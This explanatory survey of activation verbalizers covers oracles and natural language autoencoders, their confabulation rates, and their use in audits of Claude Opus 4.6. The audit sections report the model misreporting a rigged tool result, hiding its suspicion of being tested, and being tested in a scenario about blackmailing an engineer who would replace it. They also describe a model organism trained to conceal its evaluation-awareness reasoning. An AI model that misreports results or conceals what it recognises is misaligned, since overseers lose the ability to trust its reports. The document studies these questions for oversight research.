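A probe returns a number for one property that a researcher chose in advance. A verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation as input and describes it in words, can also mention things that nobody thought to look for. But its description may include information that it learned in training and that the activation doesn't contain. If it describes an activation as being about Paris, the activation may have contained "Paris", or it may have contained only "Eiffel Tower" and the verbalizer added the city.

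### Patchscopes, SelfIE and LatentQA

The earliest verbalizers needed no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. The researcher runs the model under study, called the target model, on some text and saves the activation at the last token. The researcher then writes a second prompt, such as a question about which city the text concerns, and replaces the activation at a placeholder in that prompt with the saved one. The model's continuation is the description. Usually the target model also processes the second prompt. If a different model does, the researcher must first fit a map from one model's activation space to the other's.

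This method transplants an activation into a prompt that asks about it. It works only if the model reading it processes a vector from another run, often from another layer, much as it would process one of its own.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained the reader instead, also in 2024. For their task, LatentQA, they needed questions about activations with known answers. They got these from system prompts, the instructions that set up a conversation. If the system prompt includes an instruction to be formal, a researcher can save activations from the conversation and train a copy of the model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. Their reader receives the activations at every token rather than just one.

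### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to train a language model, the oracle, to answer any question about an activation, including kinds of question that were not in its training data. They used about a million training examples. About 64,000 were questions about system prompts, and 336,000 were yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. These prediction examples don't need human labels, so more can be made from any text.

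For its open models, the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the state $h_i$ at a placeholder becomes

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the activation from the target model. The formula gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own state. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of $v_i$. The activations $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ would look identical to it, even if the target model used the difference in length.

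### Natural language autoencoders

Training on questions limits researchers to properties for which they already have answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by training two copies of the target model together. One is the verbalizer, which receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The other is the reconstructor. It consists of the layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned linear map and shift, and it has to turn the description back into the original vector. The training loss is the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

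$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor. Researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Suppose activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$, and the reconstructions leave an error of 0.15. The fraction is then $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned $\bar h$ would score 0.

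Before this training, both copies need some idea of what a description looks like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model reading them would be "thinking about", then fine-tuned both copies on its written guesses. At that stage the fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase, the verbalizer describes activations and training reinforces the descriptions that lead to smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the autoencoders of three Claude models.

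### Why the loss doesn't require true statements

The loss compares two vectors and never checks the description against the text. Suppose an operation $\sigma$ swaps the words "Paris" and "Rome" wherever they occur. Let a new verbalizer apply $\sigma$ to everything the old one would have written, and let a new reconstructor undo the swap before reading:

$$R'(V'(h)) = R(\sigma(\sigma(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).$$

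The new pair has the same loss, although its descriptions always use "Rome" to mean Paris. Any code that the reconstructor can reverse would give the same loss, including one that no person could read.

The initial training on Claude's guesses and a penalty for drifting from the style learned there keep the descriptions in ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the initial training, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained rose. With the initial training, they found little sign that the descriptions used a private code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the fraction only slightly.

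Descriptions in readable English can still be false. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) initialized an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with entirely implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as autoencoders initialized with plausible ones, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were still implausible. Irrelevant statements or a prevailing mood in the initial guesses did less harm. The plausibility of an ordinary autoencoder's descriptions therefore depends heavily on its initial guesses, and a good reconstruction score is no evidence that those guesses were right.

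Consistent with this result, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They prefer a test that doesn't depend on the description, such as changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour.

In one such test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of cases. This ties the description to something that affects the output, though the added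 vector may simply have made "mouse" more likely. Replacing the state with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer at which earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

### Reading the model or reading its text

A verbalizer would be most useful if it revealed something the input text doesn't. Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They checked whether earlier tests of verbalizers required such information. In those tests, a text might mention the United States, for example, and the verbalizer would have to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and text, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers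 on six kinds of question.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations at every token, after training on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, without training (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Despite the tie in Llama, the trained reader may still have learned something from the target model's processing. It did better than the text-only model at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). But a high score on these questions can't be evidence of privileged information when a model that never saw an activation does as well.

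In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama. With activations from all tokens at layer 15, this procedure scored 0.64 on average, slightly above the trained verbalizer's 0.61 at the same layer. It isn't surprising that the text can be recovered, since different prompts almost never produce the same activations. The experiment shows that verbalizers could get such scores by recovering the text and reporting nothing else, though it doesn't show that they work this way.

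Results also depended heavily on which model read the activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its average score was about 0.08, compared with 0.64 for Llama reading its own. Ministral could answer most of the questions when given the text, scoring 0.68, but it evidently couldn't extract even the subject of the text from Llama's activations. As with activations transplanted between models, information that one network can use may be inaccessible to another. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite two groups whose verbalizers could interpret a different model's activations, though one of those groups found that models explained their own computations better than another model's.

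### When the reader and the target know different things

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes, including country of origin, favourite food and favourite sport. They trained the target model on biographies of these people, gave it new prompts about them, and asked a verbalizer that had never seen the biographies to name the attributes.

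In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so anyone could guess that someone named Maria Silva might come from Brazil or Portugal. The trained verbalizer named the right country in 72 percent of cases. In another version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and its accuracy fell to 3 percent. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, which means it was mostly reporting its own associations with the names. When both the names and the attributes were invented words, Patchscopes and the trained verbalizer never answered correctly.

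Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the invented world too, where each attribute had at most ten possible values. Averaged over the six attributes, its answers were right 24 percent of the time when the target model had also learned the facts, and 27 percent when the target hadn't. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the first comes from people held out for testing, and guessing from so few options would produce some right answers. Still, if the verbalizer had been reporting what the target had learned, it should have scored close to zero with a target that hadn't learned the facts.

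Zero accuracy on a test like this doesn't show whether the missing facts were in the activations. In the version with short lists, a linear probe trained on the target's activations did no better than the verbalizers, at about 25 percent. Karvonen and colleagues found that their own target models answered over 80 percent of open questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions. Knowledge this fragile may not appear in the activations at a person's name, even if the model can produce it when asked.

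Activation Oracles did somewhat better. They were tested on shuffled attributes, and the target's prompt contained only "My name is" and a name, so the facts appeared nowhere in it. Their accuracy in open models rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with it, and it reached 35 percent in Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models.

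A game with secret words provides clearer evidence. Researchers fine-tune 20 copies of a model, each to give hints about a different word without writing it. An oracle then has to name the word from one copy's activations. Without activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 copies, so it couldn't be right more than 5 percent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports accuracies of 22 to 43 percent for four oracles, each tested on 6,000 samples with free-form answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and had an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models.

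So verbalizers can convey information that isn't in the text. The secret words are a favourable case, because fine-tuning trained each target model specifically to keep hinting at one word. A model may have learned where Maria Silva comes from, but its training did much less to make it represent that fact while reading her name.

### One activation or many

The gap between Li and colleagues' scores, 0.38 for one activation and 0.64 for many, may not come only from what a single activation leaves out. The reader of many activations had also trained on LatentQA, while Patchscopes, which read one activation, had no training. Patchscopes also had an advantage, because the researchers inserted the activation at each of the reader's layers in turn and counted the question as correct if the answer appeared in any of the outputs. With one source layer and one insertion layer, its average score was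 about 0.1.

The experiment with rebuilt text gives a fairer comparison, because in both conditions Llama rebuilt the text and an ordinary Llama answered the questions. The average score was 0.26 when the text was rebuilt from one activation and 0.64 when it was rebuilt from all of them. Most of the information needed to answer the questions was therefore hard to recover from the last token's state alone, even though that state in principle identifies the whole prompt.

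Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, gave an existing oracle for Qwen3-8B different numbers of activations and asked it why the model was about to go back on a step in its reasoning. The oracle's answers, graded out of 5, averaged 1.26 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations, the oracle did as well as Qwen3-8B did when given the full text and the same question, and with 50 it did better. Hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations.

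Reading more activations doesn't always give better results. In the game with secret words, Karvonen and colleagues got their best results from the single activation at the start of the assistant's turn. The word was apparently concentrated there, whereas a reason for doubting a calculation may be spread over many tokens. Finding nothing in one activation is little evidence about what the activations near it contain.

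Bauer and colleagues also tried to make oracles rely less on rebuilding the text. They had a language model split the target's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on such questions rewards an oracle for using information that the activations add to the text. Replacing the LatentQA conversations with these questions raised the average score on their set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes to the layers, training text and injection strength raised it to 0.435. One of the tests directly measures whether an oracle detects what context has added to a token, by checking that its answers differ as they should for activations at identical tokens after different earlier text. The new oracles improved considerably on this test, but Bauer and colleagues consider the gains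 in capability marginal, and their oracles still hallucinate often.

### Useful descriptions made of false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) evaluated four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They asked separately whether a reader can learn something from a description and whether its claims are true.

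In a test of usefulness, a language model saw only the description and answered questions about the source text's topic, sentiment, tense and other properties. It was right 79 to 86 percent of the time. It could also use the description to pick the real continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. In a test of truth, another judge saw both the source and the description and split the description into separate claims. Between 76 and 93 percent of these were confabulations, claims that the source contradicted or didn't support.

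One of their examples shows how both results can hold. The source text was "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description, from an autoencoder for Qwen, referred to someone's "actual full name" but wrongly gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then gave the last name as Scott Gellell, and then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. Yet from the description alone, a reader would know that the text states a person's real name, is in English and the present tense, and ends with a name. If the description is counted as making four claims, one that the text gives a real name and three about what that name is, then 75 percent of them are false, but a reader could still answer most questions about the text correctly.

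A false detail can also help the reconstructor. Suppose the activation is $(0.8, 0.6)$, where the first number reflects that the text gives a real name and the second reflects an unusual surname with a double l. From a description that mentions only a real name, the reconstructor might produce $(1, 0)$. If the description adds "Ellzell", it might produce $(0.6, 0.8)$. The squared errors are

$$(0.8 - 1)^2 + (0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.8 - 0.6)^2 + (0.6 - 0.8)^2 = 0.08.$$

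Training would reinforce the description with the wrong surname because it lets the reconstructor match the original activation more closely. "Grizzell" might have worked even better, but the verbalizer may not be able to recover the exact spelling from one activation, and the loss does not reward it for indicating that the spelling is uncertain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Claude Opus 4.6 when they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences held on average but were too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

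Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although the previous result might suggest it would fall. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation and writing defects both increased. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96, but the index and reconstruction quality both rose during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more confabulation. The two groups used different models and automated judges.

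The figure of 76 to 93 percent excludes the autoencoders' predictions about how the text would continue and their claims about the model's hidden computation, because the judge skipped both. Many of the sources were probably also harder than usual. Jonn Hart's is a single sentence, but the retrained autoencoders had learned from web documents of at least 128 tokens. A verbalizer trained on long documents may invent earlier text that a short source doesn't have.

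Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions contain more than the topic, using pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan doesn't help decide who lent the book. Without a description, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 50 percent. With the right description, the typical probability was 60 to 67 percent at the start of the main training and 68 to 82 percent later. Descriptions from the other sentence in a pair became much more misleading over the same period. The autoencoders had evidently learned to convey some of the details that separate similar texts, though far from reliably.

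### A reward that notices more information

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When the activation $H$ and the reconstruction $u$ both have length one, $\lVert H - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,H \cdot u$. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest expected error is therefore

$$\min_u \mathbb{E}\,\lVert H - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert.$$

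The loss depends on the description only through this average. If activations are equally likely to point right, left, up or down, the correct description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left still average to zero. The smallest possible error is 2 with or without the description, so training does not favor the more informative one.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the activation points right and noise moves it to somewhere between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to recover the original direction. The verbalizer's reward is the reconstructor's performance summed over many noise levels.

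| Model and training | Correct answers about the source | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA confabulated less in all three models and was about as useful, although its descriptions were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of its claims were still unsupported. The mathematics shows why the new reward can detect more information, but it doesn't imply that the descriptions will be true, since a wrong surname that helps to remove noise would still earn a reward.

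### Telling a true description from a near miss

A description that picks out one activation among many may still contain false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this with one released autoencoder. He compared pairs of descriptions by checking which one the autoencoder's reconstructor turned into a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description came closer than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim in the original description so that it mentioned something absent from the conversation. The original came closer than the altered version only 60.2 percent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is consistent with chance.

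This test is generous because the reconstructor could compare each result with the real activation, which a person reading the description can't do. But it may also be too strict. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as true, but if Lek and colleagues' rates apply, that description already contained many false claims. Adding one more might then make little difference, even if adding one to an otherwise accurate description would make a larger difference.

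Denamganaï also defines the informativeness of a claim as $-\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the share of all activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it scores zero. In base 2, a claim that is true of half of them scores 1 bit, and one that is true of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often right than claims about specifics. For a text on Korean historical records, the Claude autoencoder's description had the right subject but included a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Broad claims are true of more texts, so they should be right more often even if the verbalizer were equally good at both. Someone who trusts only the themes makes fewer errors but learns less about the particular activation.

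The researchers also ran the verbalizer on each of a text's last ten tokens. Claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier positions. Repetition is useful evidence because random inventions should vary from token to token, as the names for Jonn Hart did even within one description. But it isn't independent confirmation, because adjacent states share most of their context and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a systematic mistake would repeat too. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether repetition is equally informative about a model's unspoken suspicions, such as those that audits have looked for.

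### How confident a verbalizer should be

An Activation Oracle will usually answer even when the activation gives it little to go on. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to measure how far someone should trust each answer in the game with secret words. A good measure should give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and its values should match how often the answers are right. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The ranges cover all four oracles:

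| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probabilities of 20 listed candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in 21.7 percent of cases, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.78. Another oracle was, on average, more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

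Agreement between samples works better because an oracle's guesses tend to vary. Bauer and colleagues' oracle identified the secret word 46.6 percent of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were correct, but only 19.4 percent of cases remained. This filter discarded about three-fifths of the correct answers and nearly all the wrong ones.

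The oracle does better when given a list of candidates, so a wrong answer doesn't mean the information was missing. Most of its wrong answers in free text were "secret", "password", "yes" or blank, rather than other secret words. When Torrielli and colleagues made it choose among the 20 words, it picked the right one in a third to a half of those cases. Accuracy also depends on the layer. For the largest Qwen model, an oracle reading activations from halfway through the network was right 6 percent of the time in one test, compared with 41 percent from three-quarters of the way through. An auditor who asked one open question about one layer could easily conclude that a model had no secret.

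A similar problem affects yes/no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen often default to "No". On a test for flattering answers, an oracle was right half of the time, as if it were guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It ranked the cases well but classified them badly, like a probe with a badly placed threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rephrasing the question changed scores by about 10 percentage points. They prefer descriptions that the verbalizer writes without a question, because asking whether a model thinks its user is Russian already suggests an answer.

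None of these measures can detect an error that the verbalizer makes consistently. In Li and colleagues' experiment with shuffled attributes, a verbalizer that always infers Brazil from the name Maria Silva would give the same answer in 20 out of 20 samples. In the secret-word game, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how often consistent answers are correct. To do the same for claims that a model is planning something, they would first need other evidence of what the model was planning.

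## Reading activations in audits of working models

Developers now use verbalizers to investigate their own models before release, and they have to check each description against other evidence. The best-documented examples come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers unexpected language switching, misrepresented tool results and unvoiced suspicion of being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described what natural language autoencoders contributed to the audit. These case reports each start from one odd behaviour and propose an explanation that other evidence might contradict.

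### Russian replies to English prompts

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker, even at tokens before "vodka".

Later words can't affect earlier activations, so "vodka" can't have produced those early readings. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They also searched the descriptions from five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the coming reply appeared long before the reply, while other foreign languages were hardly mentioned, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random. But all five conversations contained a switch, so we can't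 tell from them how often "Russian" turns up before an ordinary English reply.

The researchers suspected faulty training data because the readings appeared so early and persistently. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model could learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

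The examples are strong evidence because they exist independently of any verbalizer, but they support the explanation of the behaviour more than the exact wording of the reading. Training on such pairs could produce a state that means "this user is a Russian speaker" or one that means "reply in Russian". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed which author the model named but not the language in which it continued a passage, so a state can affect what a model infers from a language without affecting the language it writes in. An auditor could ask the model to guess, in English, the user's nationality and see whether changing the state changes the guess.

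### A tool that returned the wrong number

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and then used that answer instead of the tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both its own number and the tool's, but more strongly to its own.

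The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graphs can't settle this, because the model could retrieve 491 from the same place whether it trusted its own arithmetic or wanted to hide the tool's result. The lack of earlier references to deception is also weak evidence that there was no plan, since verbalizers often miss information that is present. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the user can see the tool outputs, which the system prompt presented as hidden. If the model was concealing the 492, this should change its behaviour.

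### A planned rhyme

The best case for a short-term intention is the couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", where steering with an edited description changed Opus 4.6's ending from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If $z$ is the original description, $z'$ the edited one and $R$ the reconstructor, the researchers computed

$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

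and used $h'$ in place of the model's state $h$ at the line break only. At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". Some completions fell apart, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The state meets two of the conditions that Bratman's account suggests for an intention. It was present before the model wrote the line, and changing it changed the ending. It may also have shaped the words leading up to the ending, as an intention should. In the published example, "like a starving rabbit" became "like a ferocious mouse", but one pair of samples can't show that the new ending caused the new adjective.

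The experiment gives less support for the other conditions. Intentions should be consistent with each other, so a poet who intended to finish a rhyming couplet would have had a reason to drop the mouse, since neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". The steered model often kept the mouse even though the couplet no longer rhymed, which suggests that the edit mainly made a word more likely rather than replacing a plan. The experiment also doesn't test whether the plan would survive an interruption or an obstacle. If the user banned the word "rabbit" after the first line, a model that intended to rhyme should look for another ending, such as "habit".

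In a second experiment, the edit didn't name the intended output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for a random odd number, and Opus 4.6 answered with an even one. The descriptions mentioned the reward, but the model never did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference at a single token, the model gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector.

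Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The vector would then change the answer whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward some output. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

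### Suspicion that the model doesn't voice

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, so auditors want to know when a model has recognised one. The model's own remarks are an unreliable guide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

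In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

There is no ground truth for such a reading. In the secret-word game, researchers knew the word because they had trained it into the model, but nobody decided in advance what Opus 4.6 would suspect. Asking the model later is unreliable because the question may prompt it to put clues together for the first time, and it might not answer honestly. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show that the model suspected a test, since it can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

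Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They had the autoencoder describe 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of the descriptions.

| Comparison | Expected result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and real use | More suspicion in evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 2 of 50 internal coding sessions |
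| Steering toward or away from "this is a test" | More or less suspicion | The readings moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Original prompts and more realistic rewrites | Less suspicion after rewriting | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

In seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, no suspicion appeared in the model's output. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations.

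Counting a response if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If each description wrongly indicates awareness with probability $f$, and the errors are independent, the share of responses wrongly flagged is

$$1 - (1-f)^{50}.$$

This is about 5 percent when $f$ is one in a thousand, and 39 percent when $f$ is one in a hundred. A verbalizer that invents references to tests slightly more often when reading exam-like text could therefore produce a large gap between evaluations and real use. The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail evaluation, more responses expressed suspicion in their text than the measure flagged, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the expressed suspicion didn't mention it.

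Šekrst and Geld object that the readings would change in the same way if the state represented only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. In the published example of a rewrite, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in a lab, so the format changed along with the apparent purpose. The steering test has the further weakness that the verbalizer may partly have been describing the added vector, since the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads.

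Exam questions from users' homework would help to separate the explanations, because they have the format of a test but nobody is testing the model. If the readings were equally common for these questions, they would probably be about the format.

Suspicion of being tested may also matter outside evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse. Anthropic cautioned that considering whether it is in a test may simply be one way the model recognises misuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their measure only to compare conditions, and warn that a reading of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

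### A model trained to mark its suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model began to use the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model remove this reasoning from sample responses, then trained Qwen on the edited versions. The resulting model organism (a model deliberately given a property so that researchers can study it) seldom mentions evaluation in its written reasoning, but the sign in its answer is supposed to show when it believes it is being evaluated.

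They then tested whether readers could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The readers were linear probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian Lens, which uses the averaged derivatives from Anthropic's workspace study to relate activations to words. The researchers built all of them on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives AUROC just before the model begins to reason, where the readers generally did best:

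| Reader | Real chats (WildChat) | Reasoning tasks (BBH) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best version of the Jacobian Lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best oracle question | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

These figures overstate the readers' performance because they are the best of many versions. The results for the reasoning tasks may also simply reflect the first word of each prompt, which was either "Answer" or "Make" and alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97. On Triggers, one of two datasets about evaluation awareness, no reader did clearly better than chance.

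Either the readers missed the model's suspicion, or the sign doesn't quite mean suspicion. Some evidence does connect the sign with evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, telling the model it was under evaluation raised the sign's rate from 5 to 94 percent. Telling it that it was not under evaluation reduced the rate to below 1 percent on every dataset tested. Without such statements, however, the sign appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on almost none of the tasks that required tools. Across prompts, the sign correlated with the original Qwen's remarks that something looked like a test question (0.42), but not with its remarks that someone was probing its behaviour (−0.09). The sign may therefore mean something closer to "this looks like an exam", the same ambiguity Šekrst and Geld found in the readings from Opus 4.6.

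The two studies also tested readers differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared average rates between groups of conversations, while Donnelly and colleagues checked whether a reader could rank individual prompts. A reader can detect differences between group averages and still be nearly useless for judging one conversation. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, so we don't know how well these would rank individual prompts.

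### Present thoughts and past training

Model organisms have another problem, which is that their training can leave marks on activations that have nothing to do with the current text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly trained models with the models they came from. They ran both versions on the same 10,000 unrelated texts and subtracted the original activations from the new ones at the first five tokens. For text $x$, the difference is

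$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x) = \bar\delta + e(x),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average over all the texts and $e(x)$ is what remains for this one.

The average difference was easy to interpret. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences. Its average difference corresponded to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding more of it made the model mention cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist. An AI agent given such readings and allowed to send up to five prompts to each pair of models identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no readings did so for 39 percent.

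$\bar\delta$ is the same whether the text is a recipe or a football report, so it can't be a thought about either. It is a trace of past training that still affects the model's predictions. When Minder and colleagues removed this direction, the tuned models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three they tested became better at predicting unrelated text. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the models learned to represent a theme all the time because every training example shared it. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even when there was only a tenth as much of it as the original data, and broad chat training left few or none. A method that succeeds on model organisms may therefore find much less in a commercial model.

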